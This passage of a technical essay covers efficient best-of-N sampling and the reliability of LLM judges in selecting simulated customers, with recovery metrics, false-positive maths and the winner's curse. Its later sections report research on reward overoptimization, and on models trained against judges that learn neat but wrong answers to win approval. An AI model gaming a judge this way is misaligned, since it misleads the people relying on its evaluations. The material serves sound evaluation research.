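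The extra conversations are wasted only if the developer needs a single match. A developer collecting hundreds of customers for the same target can keep every match in the batch.

### Stopping when a candidate is good enough

Drawing candidates in small batches gives much of the saving of drawing them one at a time. If the developer draws batches of 16 and stops after the first batch with a match, or after ten batches, then at *p* = 0.02 they have a 96% chance of success and draw 56 candidates on average. A single fixed batch needs about 150 candidates for a similar chance.

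Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, apply this idea to graded scores:

1. Divide the budget of N candidates into smaller batches.
2. Draw one batch and find the highest-scoring candidate so far.
3. Stop if its score is above a threshold, and otherwise draw the next batch.
4. If the budget runs out, return the best candidate or nothing at all.

In a test with a 270-million-parameter model that wrote positive film reviews, splitting a maximum of 32 samples into two batches of 16 cut the average time by 23%, from 7.98 to 6.16 seconds.

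The method needs a score that shows whether an answer is good enough. Reward models usually learn from comparisons between two answers, so their scores can rank candidates without showing whether any of them is acceptable. Rho and Lee trained theirs on simulated choices that included rejecting both answers, so that a score of zero marks the line between acceptable and unacceptable. They also tested a stricter version whose threshold rises with the number of candidates drawn. To set those thresholds, they generated 75,000 responses, 150 for each of 500 prompts. The time per output doesn't include this work.

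The same procedure works with an LLM judge that scores from 0 to 10, once the developer has read some of the scored transcripts and set a pass mark. The judge scores only finished candidates, so this is the easiest saving to apply to whole conversations.

Other stopping rules estimate whether another candidate would improve the best score enough to justify the compute needed to generate it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) stops when the best score so far is high enough that another candidate isn't worth generating. Its method matched the reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer generations. *BEACON* (2025) estimates the spread of scores as it samples and stops sooner when candidates score alike.

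A rule that stops when scores are similar could be a problem for rare targets. At *p* = 0.02, there is an 82% chance that the first ten candidates all miss. If they all score near zero, the rule may end the search when the developer needs to keep drawing. A developer who only needs a match can avoid this by drawing until a candidate reaches a pass mark or the number of draws reaches a fixed limit.

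### Dropping candidates before they are finished

Best-of-N uses as much compute to finish a bad response as a good one. Speculative rejection, a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues, was an early attempt to avoid this. It starts with so many responses that the GPU would run out of memory if it finished them all. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished responses and the algorithm drops the lowest-scoring fraction, for example half. The rest continue until memory is nearly full again, and the process repeats. The algorithm then returns the highest-scoring finished response.

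With Llama-3-8B and one of the reward models tested, best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match the score that speculative rejection reached on one GPU in a similar time. The gain was smaller for a model that wrote shorter responses, because there were fewer chances to drop a response.

The method works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example with 1,000 responses, Sun and colleagues found that the ideal cut-off score after 256 tokens would have saved about 85.5% of the tokens and still kept the best response. That cut-off isn't known in advance, so the algorithm rejects a fixed fraction of responses instead.

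A developer could do something similar with simulated customers by running 100 conversations for two turns, scoring them with the judge, and continuing only the best 30. This might work well for a trait that shows early, such as terse writing, but it could go badly wrong when the target is a customer who gives up before paying. In the previous section's example, two-thirds of the customers who gave up had opened politely, and a judge scoring for early signs of quitting would probably drop them first. Dropping conversations this way is riskier than abandoning one at a message that rules out a match, because the judge has to predict how the conversation will end.

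*STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) selects even earlier. Its algorithm draws a short block of tokens and scores the text so far. If the score r reaches a threshold τ, it accepts the block. Otherwise it accepts with probability e^((r − τ)/β), where a smaller β makes it stricter. After a rejection it draws another block. The threshold rises as the text grows, so early blocks pass more easily than later ones.

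In their main experiment, Quamar and colleagues set N to about 10 so that STARS and best-of-N had the same compute budget, and then compared quality. STARS had the higher win rate against ordinary sampling in 10 of 18 comparisons, and best-of-N had the higher rate in the other 8. This supports similar quality with the same compute. The experiment doesn't measure whether STARS saves compute, though STARS is sometimes grouped with methods that use less than best-of-N.

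Both methods need a judge that can score unfinished text. Quamar and colleagues note that reward models are usually trained on complete responses and can be unreliable on partial ones, so they used models intended for partial text. If an LLM judge's prompt was written for finished conversations, the developer would have to change the question, for example to how likely the customer is to give up later, and check the judge's answers against how the conversations end.

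### Rules that a program can check

Larger savings are possible without changing the distribution when a program can detect that an unfinished text has already failed. Parys and colleagues' method, CARS, does this. As the generator writes an output, a checker finds, at each position, every next token that would make success impossible. CARS stores these failed continuations in a tree, subtracts their probability and rescales the rest, so the generator can never produce them again. This removes only outputs that would have failed, so the results still follow the exact conditional distribution.

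In one example, a generator should write sums such as 1+0+1 but instead writes "0++". Recording only that failed beginning removes 9% of the probability from later draws, while recording all the dead ends next to the path removes more than 60%.

When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated chemical structures, plain rejection sampling needed 793 samples to get 100 valid molecules, and CARS needed 183. For 1,034 database queries, CARS reduced the number of samples from 2,126 to 1,146, a smaller reduction because about half of the plain samples were already valid. CARS works poorly when mistakes become visible only late in a text, because each failure then rules out very little.

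Lipkin and colleagues instead reduce the time spent checking tokens. Blocking invalid tokens normally means testing the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, at every step. Their sampler draws one token and tests it. If the token is invalid, the sampler excludes it and draws again. This gives the same distribution as blocking, typically after two or three tests. On a pattern-matching task, the average time per output fell from 6.91 to 0.13 seconds, about 50 times faster.

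It also has the same distortion as blocking, which the full method, adaptive weighted rejection sampling, is designed to correct. After finding a valid token, the sampler continues until it finds another. It then estimates the total probability of all valid tokens as

> (1 − ψ) / (n + 1)

where ψ is the combined probability of the tokens it rejected before the first valid one, and n is the number it rejected in both rounds. A low estimate is a sign of a dead end. The method writes several texts side by side and uses the estimates to drop those in trouble and copy the others. The correction is approximate, and it improves as the number of texts grows.

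The weighted method's advantage over filtering finished texts depends on the task. When the model had to write a formal description of an agent's goal, the weighted method with 5 texts was right 52.8% of the time and took 2.62 seconds. Drawing 10 complete texts and discarding the invalid ones was right 20.5% of the time and took 4.55 seconds. On database queries the two were almost equally accurate, at 60.8% and 60.0%, but the weighted method took nearly twice as long.

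Neither method suits a judge that rates whole conversations. Both need the generator's token probabilities and a reliable test of unfinished text, but an unfinished conversation can rarely be ruled out because the customer could still become impatient after almost any opening. Calling an LLM judge two or three times per token would also cost far more than it saved.

A program may still be able to check part of a target. For example, "writes short messages" could become a limit of 15 words, which the program checks before the agent replies. If a message breaks the limit, the conversation ends there, which saves the remaining generator and agent calls as well as the judgment. The developer should first check the limit against real transcripts, because some impatient customers write one very long complaint.

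## How well a judge picks among candidates

Drawing more candidates, or drawing them more efficiently, helps only if the judge can recognise a good one. Developers often check this by having the judge score a large, mixed set of outputs and correlating its scores with reference labels, such as human ratings. But a judge can reach a seemingly reassuring correlation of about 0.5 mainly by giving high scores on easy prompts and low scores on hard ones, which doesn't help it choose among several answers to the same prompt.

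### Agreement across prompts and within one prompt

In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four ordinary answers, three from Llama-3.3-70B and one from the larger Llama-405B. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with stored reference scores.

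Across all the answers, the correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47. Selection depends on differences between answers to the same prompt, so Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from the scores of its four answers, for both the judge and the reference, and correlated the results. This within-prompt correlation was only 0.27.

The overall figure is higher because most of the variation lies between prompts: 74% of it for the judge's scores and 81% for the reference scores. The overall correlation is a weighted sum:

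> overall = between-prompt correlation × √(0.74 × 0.81) + within-prompt correlation × √(0.26 × 0.19)

The second term comes to 0.06. The other 0.41 reflects agreement about which prompts tend to get good answers, and best-of-N can't use that.

The gap between the overall and within-prompt correlations narrows when answers to the same prompt differ more. On 512 maths problems with 32 answers each, differences between problems accounted for only 30% of the variation in correctness. The overall correlation was 0.38 and the within-prompt correlation was 0.30.

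Rescaling the judge's scores doesn't help either, since any rescaling that preserves their order leaves the same candidate with the highest score. When Landesberg rescaled the scores of five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but the quality of the selected answers hardly changed.

### How much of the possible gain the judge recovers

Landesberg's main measure is recovery, the share of the possible gain from selection that the judge achieves:

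> recovery = (judge's picks − random picks) / (best candidates − random picks)

Each term is quality averaged over all prompts. Recovery is 100% if the judge always finds the best candidate and 0% if it does no better than chance.

In Landesberg's example, four candidates have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. Perfect selection gives 0.90 and a random pick gives 0.74 on average. If the judge gives all four the same score, the developer has to pick at random and gains nothing from drawing four. Picking the second-best candidate would be worse than picking at random, because its quality of 0.70 is below the random average. Recovery on this prompt would then be −27%.

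In the main test, GPT-5 recovered 21.0% of the possible gain. It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for random picking.

Landesberg also derives a useful rule of thumb. If quality and scores follow normal distributions and never tie, recovery equals the within-prompt correlation. With both measured in standard deviations, a candidate's expected quality is its score multiplied by that correlation, so the top-scoring candidate achieves the same fraction of the best possible gain, whatever N is. The rule predicts 27% for GPT-5, a little above the actual 21.0%. It also fits five judges that Landesberg tested on a shared sample of 500 prompts:

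| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The choice of judge makes a large difference, and GPT-5.2 did well. Landesberg suggests that a within-prompt correlation of 0.17 is enough for 25% recovery. That looks optimistic, since GPT-5 had a correlation of 0.27 and recovered less than 25%.

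The results also depend on which candidates are in the test. Landesberg's data has a fifth answer to each prompt that was deliberately written to be bad. Including it raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82 and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%, although the judge was no better at ordering the other four. Landesberg therefore recommends testing on candidates of similar quality. When the target behaviour is rare, however, most candidates will be obvious misses that the judge has to reject, so the test should contain the same mixture of candidates that the developer's generator produces.

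### Tied scores

GPT-5 could give 101 different scores but used about 20. As a result, 67% of the pairs of answers to the same prompt had equal scores, compared with 16% for the reference. In a sample of 500 prompts, at least two answers tied for the top score on 99% of prompts, so the final choice was usually partly random.

Adding levels to the scoring scale won't help if the judge keeps using the same few numbers, but having fewer levels can reduce recovery. For a judge with a fixed amount of noise, Landesberg reports recovery of 57.6% with continuous scores, 54.9% with 20 levels, 51.1% with 10 and 40.8% with 5.

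The developer can also score each candidate several times and average the results, which helps because a judge's scores for the same response vary. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) collected ten ratings per response and found that at least one in five differed from the judge's most frequent rating. Averaging five scores per answer cut Landesberg's rate of ties for the top score from 99% to 29%, but raised accuracy only from 48.4% to 51.4%. Rescoring only the top two candidates, and only when their scores were close, reached 51.0% with 7.7 calls per prompt instead of 20. Asking the judge to reason step by step before scoring lowered accuracy from 39% to 35% in a test on 300 prompts.

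When the aim is to match a behaviour, a tie in the judge's scores does harm if it is between a message that matches and one that doesn't. Ties between matching messages are harmless, because choosing among them at random keeps the generator's mixture.

### Comparing two candidates directly

Scoring each candidate alone is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, the judge sees two candidates together and says which is better. Landesberg tried both methods with GPT-5 on the same 7,000 pairs:

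| | Pointwise | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Ties | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Recovery | 21.1% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 of these pairs, the pointwise scores tied although the reference preferred one answer. Pairwise judging chose a winner in 97.9% of them, with an accuracy of 78.5%. So the model could often tell the answers apart even when its pointwise scores tied. Both percentages are somewhat inflated because 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer.

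Choosing between two candidates is easier than choosing among four, and pairwise judging lost its advantage in a stricter best-of-4 test. Landesberg had the judge compare every candidate with every other and counted the tokens:

| Judge | Prompts | Method | Calls per prompt | Recovery | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | Pointwise | 4 | 26.2% | 199,087 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | Pairwise | 6 | 12.3% | 478,549 |
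| GPT-5 | 40 | Pointwise | 4 | 79.8% | 180,389 |
| GPT-5 | 40 | Pairwise | 6 | 68.6% | 370,950 |

Pairwise judging used more than twice as many tokens as pointwise judging and picked worse candidates. The samples are small, and GPT-5's pointwise recovery was 79.8% here but 21.0% in the main test, so these figures are not a reliable guide to other sets of prompts. They do show that pairwise judging does not automatically improve selection.

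The number of calls for pairwise judging also grows quickly. Comparing every pair of N candidates takes N(N − 1)/2 calls, which is 6 for 4 candidates, 120 for 16 and 130,816 for 512. In the previous section's example, scoring 16 whole conversations took 15,200 judge tokens. Comparing every pair of them would take 204,000, more than the 181,600 tokens that the generator, agent and judge originally used in total. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel any preference for the first or second position, would double that. A knockout tournament needs only 15 comparisons and about 25,500 tokens, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best candidate.

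### Choosing among several long candidates

More candidates also give the judge more chances to go wrong. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested judges on the work of research agents, which search for information and write reports. They had a language model insert one specific error into a copy of an agent's work record or final report, and human annotators checked the results. A judge succeeded only if it scored the original higher than the copy, so a tie counted as a failure.

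When comparing the original with one altered copy, the best judges succeeded on 45.7% of reasoning errors, 54.5% of tool-use errors and 47.5% of report errors. Their accuracy fell when they had to pick the original from a set with four to seven altered copies. It fell most on the long records of the agent's steps and less on the final reports.

Part of the fall occurs because the original has to outscore every altered copy instead of just one. The judge scores each candidate alone, so its scores don't change as the set grows. A developer choosing among 16 conversations faces the same problem whenever only one of them is a good match. The test is also hard because its candidates differ only in one edited passage, while separately sampled conversations usually differ throughout.

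GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 37.1% to 55.7% when it scored individual reasoning steps instead of the whole record. However, some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to see in the complete text. For simulated customers, a judge might do best scoring single messages for curtness and whole conversations for a gradual loss of patience.

Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *When the Judge Should Not Decide*, report a case in which using a judge was worse than using none. They drew four answers to each of 30 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several passages, and had a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model choose. They compared its choices with the first answer drawn and with the most common answer:

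| Method | HotpotQA, 30 questions | HotpotQA, 300 questions | GSM8K school maths, 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 13.3% | 15.3% | 55.4% |
| Most common answer | 20.0% | 15.3% | 55.8% |
| Judge's choice | 10.0% | 15.7% | 56.8% |

On 30 questions, those percentages correspond to 4, 6 and 3 correct answers. A gap of one or three questions could easily be luck, and the judge was slightly ahead in the larger tests, so it is fairer to conclude that this small judge added almost nothing.

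Zhang and colleagues got better results from the same judge by limiting when its choice could replace the most common answer. The judge's choice had to appear word for word in the source passages, and the most common answer had to be absent from them. With a similar rule for answers that the model had reworked, the method got 8 of the 30 right. Simulated customers rarely write identical messages, so there is no most common message to use as a default, but a program can still reject a candidate that gets the travel date wrong, no matter how impatient it sounds.

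### When people disagree about the target

Whether a message sounds impatient depends on who reads it, unlike whether a maths answer is right. In *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three people and an LLM judge answer the same checklist questions about chatbot responses. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Kappa was 0.62 among the people, and 0.60 to 0.70 between the people and the judge.

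Agreement varied widely across the criteria in those averages. Kappa between each person and the judge was at least 0.76 on whether a response embodied its persona, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on whether its tone suited the task. On whether its style stayed consistent across turns, kappa was as low as 0.06 for one annotator. A developer can expect the judge to agree with people more on "objects to repeated questions" than on "sounds curt throughout".

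Even high agreement on persona does not resolve Landesberg's problem. Ji and colleagues scored this criterion only on the responses written with a persona, which gives one response per task. The figure therefore measures how well the judge agrees with people across different personas, and is little evidence of how well it chooses among candidates for one persona. The same limitation applies to *PersonaForge* (2026), a user simulator whose developers call their judge reliable partly because its scores correlate at 0.84 with human ratings. If some personas are easier for the generator to play, both the judge and humans will score them higher, which will raise the correlation.

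Raw percentages can also be misleading. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve different kinds of user, two annotators agreed with the judge 88% to 91% of the time on whether a simulated user clearly expressed a trait. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.54 to 0.59. These figures imply that chance alone would produce agreement about three-quarters of the time, because one label is much more common than the other. Similarly, if a behaviour appears in 2% of outputs, a judge that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but never detects it.

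Some personas are also harder to recognise than others. Two annotators for *Drift-Bench* (2026) sorted 198 responses into five persona types and chose the same type 81% of the time. They agreed most on "dependent" and "rational" and least on "intuitive", so a single average across all targets would hide the weakest result.

Changing the judge can also change the reference score. When Tennenholtz and colleagues scored real people's conversations against profiles of their own cognitive traits, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an average of 0.72 and GPT-5.6 gave 0.58, so a pass mark chosen for one judge may be wrong for another. Judges can also disagree about the direction of an effect. Ji and colleagues had four judges rate the same responses. Two rated chatbots as more consistent across turns when they were given a persona, and the other two rated them as less consistent.

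In *ANIMASK* (2026), a study of role play, a judge passes if it agrees with the human majority at least as well as the humans agree with each other. This practical standard is slightly lenient, because a majority verdict is less noisy than one person's. Forcing several ratings into one correct label is also risky. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) shows that where people can reasonably disagree, common validation methods can pick a judge that performs up to 34% worse than one chosen by other methods.

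### What to measure before relying on a judge

The cheapest check is to show people the judge's pick beside a random candidate for the same target, without saying which is which. If they don't clearly prefer the pick, the extra candidates are wasted. A fuller test takes more work:

1. Choose the targets and the points in the conversation where the judge will have to select.
2. Draw candidates from the generator that will be used, with the same prompt and settings.
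3. Have at least two people rate every candidate without seeing the judge's scores.
4. Run the judge as planned, including its rule for breaking ties.
5. For each target, calculate the within-prompt correlation, the rate of ties at the top and the recovery.

The developer can get a ceiling for the judge by picking candidates with one person's ratings and grading the picks with the second person's. If this gives a recovery of 50%, a judge with a recovery of 45% is doing nearly as well as a person could.

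Recovery can also be calculated when the target is either present or absent. Suppose 4% of messages are impatient and the developer uses best-of-16. A random pick matches 4% of the time. At least one of the 16 candidates matches 48% of the time, so that is the highest rate any judge could achieve. If 20% of the judge's picks match, recovery is (20 − 4)/(48 − 4), or 36%. For a developer who keeps every candidate above a pass mark, the corresponding test is how many matches and how many non-matches the judge accepts.

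Precise estimates require many ratings. With reference labels for about 490 of the prompts, Landesberg's 95% interval for recovery ran from 17% to 29%. Rating four candidates for each of that many prompts takes nearly 2,000 ratings from each person.

In the test that most resembles customer simulation, Landesberg drew four answers per prompt from a single generator, as a developer would, and had GPT-4.1-mini choose among them, with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The test had only 24 prompts, though. If precision scales as it did in the main test, the margin of error is about 27 percentage points either way, so the judge could have been useless or about as good as GPT-5 was in the main test.

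## How selection magnifies the judge's errors

A judge can agree well with people on the average candidate and still be wrong about most of the candidates it selects. A candidate gets a high score either because it matches the target or because the judge overrates it, and selection keeps both kinds. When selection keeps every candidate above a pass mark, false positives limit the share of kept outputs that match the target, and drawing more candidates does not raise that limit. With best-of-N, any feature the judge wrongly rewards becomes stronger in the selected outputs as N grows.

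### False positives when the target is rare

Suppose 1% of the generator's customers threaten to cancel their booking, and the developer draws 10,000 candidates to find them. The judge accepts 90% of the matching candidates (its true-positive rate, or TPR) and 5% of the others (its false-positive rate, or FPR). It keeps 90 of the 100 matches, but also 495 of the 9,900 non-matches. Only 90 of the 585 kept customers, about 15%, threaten to cancel. In general,

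> share of kept outputs that match = p × TPR / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. If the developer draws 100,000 candidates, the judge keeps ten times as many customers and 15% of them match, as before. This judge also looks good in an ordinary test, because it classifies 95% of all candidates correctly.

Selection multiplies the odds of a match by the judge's true-positive rate divided by its false-positive rate. That ratio is 18 here, so odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and about 15% of the kept customers match. Accepting every true match would raise this share only to 17%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to 65%, and a prompt that made 10% of the generator's customers threaten to cancel would raise it to 67%. At the original match rate of 1%, the judge could accept only about one in 1,000 non-matches if 90% of the kept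 customers were to match. To be 95% confident that the judge meets this standard, the developer would need to test it on about 3,000 labelled non-matches and find no false positives.

Requiring the candidate to pass twice would multiply the odds by 18 again and bring the share to 77%, but only if the judge's errors on the two checks were independent. A judge that mistakes a question about the cancellation policy for a threat will probably do so both times.

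Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan examined this limit in programming in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They had models write solutions to short coding tasks until one passed the benchmark's unit tests, then used a larger set of hidden tests to check whether the passing solutions were correct. Weaker models' passing solutions failed the hidden tests more often. If a strong model's first attempt is correct more often than a weak model's passing solutions are, the weak model can't catch up by drawing more samples.

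Stroebl and colleagues also weighed the benefit of right solutions against the harm from false positives. By this measure, the best number of attempts was often below 10, even when computation was free. If a false positive did more harm than a right solution did good, the best number for a weak model could be zero.

More attempts can lower quality because tasks differ in difficulty, and the ones that need many attempts produce the most false positives. The same is true of simulated customers. Suppose half of a developer's targets are common, with a match rate of 20%, and half are rare, with a match rate of 1%. With the same judge as before, 82% of accepted customers match for common targets and 15% for rare ones. If the developer draws at most five candidates per target, 64% of all accepted customers match, because most of them belong to common targets. If the developer keeps drawing until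 every target has an accepted customer, only 49% match.

### What best-of-N adds to the winner

With a graded judge, a simple model shows how the error grows. Let each candidate's score be

> score = match + 0.5 × feature

where "match" is how well the candidate really fits the target, and "feature" is something irrelevant that the judge rewards anyway, such as elaborate wording. Both follow independent normal distributions with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score then has variance 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and its standard deviation is about 1.118.

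Knowing a candidate's score gives a best estimate of each part. The covariance of match with the score is 1, so the expected match is 1/1.25, or 0.8, times the score. The covariance of the feature with the score is 0.5, so the expected feature is 0.4 times the score. The highest of N independent standard normal values has an expected value a(N), which is 1.77 for N = 16 and 3.04 for N = 512. The highest score averages 1.118 × a(N), and the selected candidate therefore has

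> expected match = 0.8 × 1.118 × a(N) = 0.894 × a(N)
>
> expected feature = 0.4 × 1.118 × a(N) = 0.447 × a(N)

For large N, a(N) grows roughly as the square root of 2 ln N, so both values keep rising, though more and more slowly.

| N | Winner's score | Match | Feature | Match minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.15 | 0.92 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| 16 | 1.97 | 1.58 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
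| 64 | 2.62 | 2.10 | 1.05 | 1.16 |
| 512 | 3.40 | 2.72 | 1.36 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 4.31 | 3.45 | 1.72 | 0.66 |

At N = 512, the selected customer is 2.7 standard deviations above average on match, compared with 3.0 for a perfect judge. The selected customer is also 1.4 standard deviations above average on the feature. If the feature does no harm, the developer loses little adherence. The group of selected customers is still distorted, because nearly all of them have more of the feature than a typical customer.

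The last column covers the case where the feature does harm. An example is exaggeration, which does little damage in small amounts but ruins the customer in large ones, so the harm equals the feature squared. The figures show the change from an unselected candidate. Quality now peaks at an N of about 50 and then falls, while the judge's score keeps rising.

Averaging several scores per candidate, which reduces random error, does not help here, because the judge rewards the feature every time.

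Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured a curve of this shape in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings are expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller reward models on its ratings. They then ran best-of-N with the small models as judges. As N grew, the large model's score for the winners first rose and then fell. They fitted it with

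> d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the generator, and α and β are constants for each small model. The last column of the table has nearly the same form, with a(N) in place of d.

Later work found the same decline in real accuracy, but only with some judges. Huang and colleagues had Phi-3-Mini answer school maths problems and used each of four reward models to select the best of 8,192 answers. Compared with an unselected answer, accuracy ended 5.6% lower with the weakest reward model and 13.1% higher with the strongest. A good enough judge can therefore delay the decline beyond any N a developer is likely to use.

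### The optimizer's curse

At N = 512 in the table, the winner's score is 3.40 but its match is 2.72. The judge has no bias on average, because the feature averages zero over all candidates. But a candidate is more likely to win if the judge overrates it, so the winner's score is too high. Statisticians call this the optimizer's curse, or the winner's curse.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give the size of the effect for normally distributed scores:

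> expected overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × a(N)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the candidates' scores, and h is the share of the score variance that comes from true differences in quality. In the model above, h is 0.8, so the overstatement is 0.2 × 1.118 × 3.04 = 0.68, the gap between 3.40 and 2.72. Keeping only candidates that clear a threshold adds to the overstatement when most candidates are bad. In Hu and Tang's example, a change makes a system worse by exactly one standard deviation of the measurement error. If the developer accepts the change only when it appears to help, the accepted measurements are too high by 1.53 of those standard deviations on average.

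Hu and Tang tested the formula on language models that improve their own instructions. In each round, a Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, scored them on a small set of test questions, and kept the best one if it beat the current version. To estimate the true gain, Hu and Tang also scored versions on 600 questions that this process never used. For changes accepted in the first round, the gain on the small set overstated the true gain by an average of 9.1 percentage points with 16 questions and 3.2 points with 64. When adjusted to cover only accepted changes, the formula predicted 9.0 and 3.8 points. Its predictions were close on average but several points off for single tasks.

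The overstatement grows when a loop reuses the same questions. In a pre-registered study, the final instructions scored 13 to 20 points higher on a reused set of 16 questions than on unused ones. With 256 questions, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found that stricter rules for accepting a change gave no better results over whole runs than keeping whatever scored best. Measuring the gain on 64 questions that had played no part in selection removed the average bias, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

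The developer of a simulated customer should likewise never report the selecting judge's scores as evidence that the selected customers match the target behaviour. But fresh measurements help less here than in Hu and Tang's loops, where the error came from having few questions and new questions brought new errors. A judge that overrates elaborate wording will overrate it again, whether it rescores the same transcript or scores a new one, so the developer needs a grader that makes different mistakes.

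### Approval without success

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) provides the clearest recent measurement of both effects. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, then judge them without running them or seeing a correct solution. Unit tests hidden from the judge determined which programs worked.

With one program per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the true success rate. When the judge picked the best of 16, the gap grew to 58.8 points. The success rate hardly changed, rising from 27% to 29%, but the judge approved about 88% of the programs it picked.

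The judge could partly tell working programs from faulty ones. In a related test on single programs, it accepted about 88% of the working ones and 45% of the faulty ones. About 30% of the programs worked, so the formula for a pass mark gives a 46% success rate among accepted programs. Best-of-16 did much worse, probably for the reason Stroebl and colleagues identified. When the generator can't solve a problem, all 16 programs are wrong, and the judge needs to make only one mistake to approve a faulty program.

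Other judges scored the same 1,920 programs. Qwen3-8B, a larger model from the same family, still had a gap of 0.378, and Gemma-3-12B had a gap of 0.522. For Llama-3.1-8B, the wording of the judge prompt mattered more than the programs. With a strict instruction, it rejected so many working programs that the gap was −0.106, while with a lenient one the gap was +0.722.

#### Training against the judge

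Zhou also used the judge's verdicts for training, which applies more pressure than choosing among 16 candidates. Qwen3-4B answered school maths questions, judged its own answers, and learned to prefer those it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou deliberately kept accuracy low by making the model answer without first working through the problem. After two rounds, the judge's approval rate had risen from 72% to 94%, while accuracy had stayed at about 20%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of approved ones, with everything else the same, approval did not become inflated and accuracy rose by 3 points. This shows that the judge's verdicts, rather than the training method, caused the inflation.

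The new wrong answers were shorter and neatly laid out, with mistakes in the arithmetic. They also got past judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, the model itself | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all agreeing | 44% | 55% |

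Requiring three judges from different families to agree still let through more than half of the wrong answers. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, but that is only part of the explanation. Training had raised every judge's false-positive rate, so 47% of the wrong answers would have passed all three judges even if their mistakes had been unrelated. Using the three-judge verdict as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers that the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

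These results come from small models, and the effect is not inevitable. When Zhou repeated the training with Gemma-3-12B, approval became inflated in three of five runs. The gap between approval and accuracy also can't exceed the share of wrong answers, since only wrong answers can receive undeserved approval. When Zhou let the Qwen models reason before answering, accuracy rose to between 76% and 88%, and the gap after training was only 9 to 13 points. A developer selecting for a rare behaviour has much more room for error, because if 2% of the generator's customers match the target, the other 98% are potential false positives.

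#### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself before scoring made little difference, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer, compare it with the candidate's, and accept only if the two agreed. With the candidate still in view, the same model accepted 1.2% of the wrong answers. Hiding the candidate until the judge had answered worked equally well, and the judge still accepted 97% of the correct answers.

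This works because a judge that answers the question independently can accept a wrong candidate only by making the same mistake. Its false-positive rate therefore can't exceed its error rate, which was 7% on these questions. If the false-positive rate is higher, the candidate must be influencing the judge's answer. When Zhou used these independent verdicts as the training reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

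Having the judge answer first works only if the judge can do the task. In the coding test, it reduced the best-of-16 gap from 0.378 to 0.227 for Qwen3-8B, but increased it from 0.588 to 0.637 for Qwen3-1.7B, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. Going from 8 to 14 billion parameters brought no further improvement.

It also needs an answer that the judge can check for agreement, but an impatient customer has no single correct next message. The closest equivalent would be for the judge to list what an impatient customer would and wouldn't do at this point in the conversation before it sees any candidates, then score them against the list. Zhou leaves such written criteria to future work, so a developer would have to test whether they help.

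### Length and self-preference in current judges

Best-of-N amplifies whichever features the judge overrates. Earlier judges were known to overrate length, but this is now much less common in the best ones. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges on sets of 30 answers made up of true and false statements. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no information. Each judge compared the answers in pairs. Five answers in each set contained no false statements, and these should have won the most comparisons.

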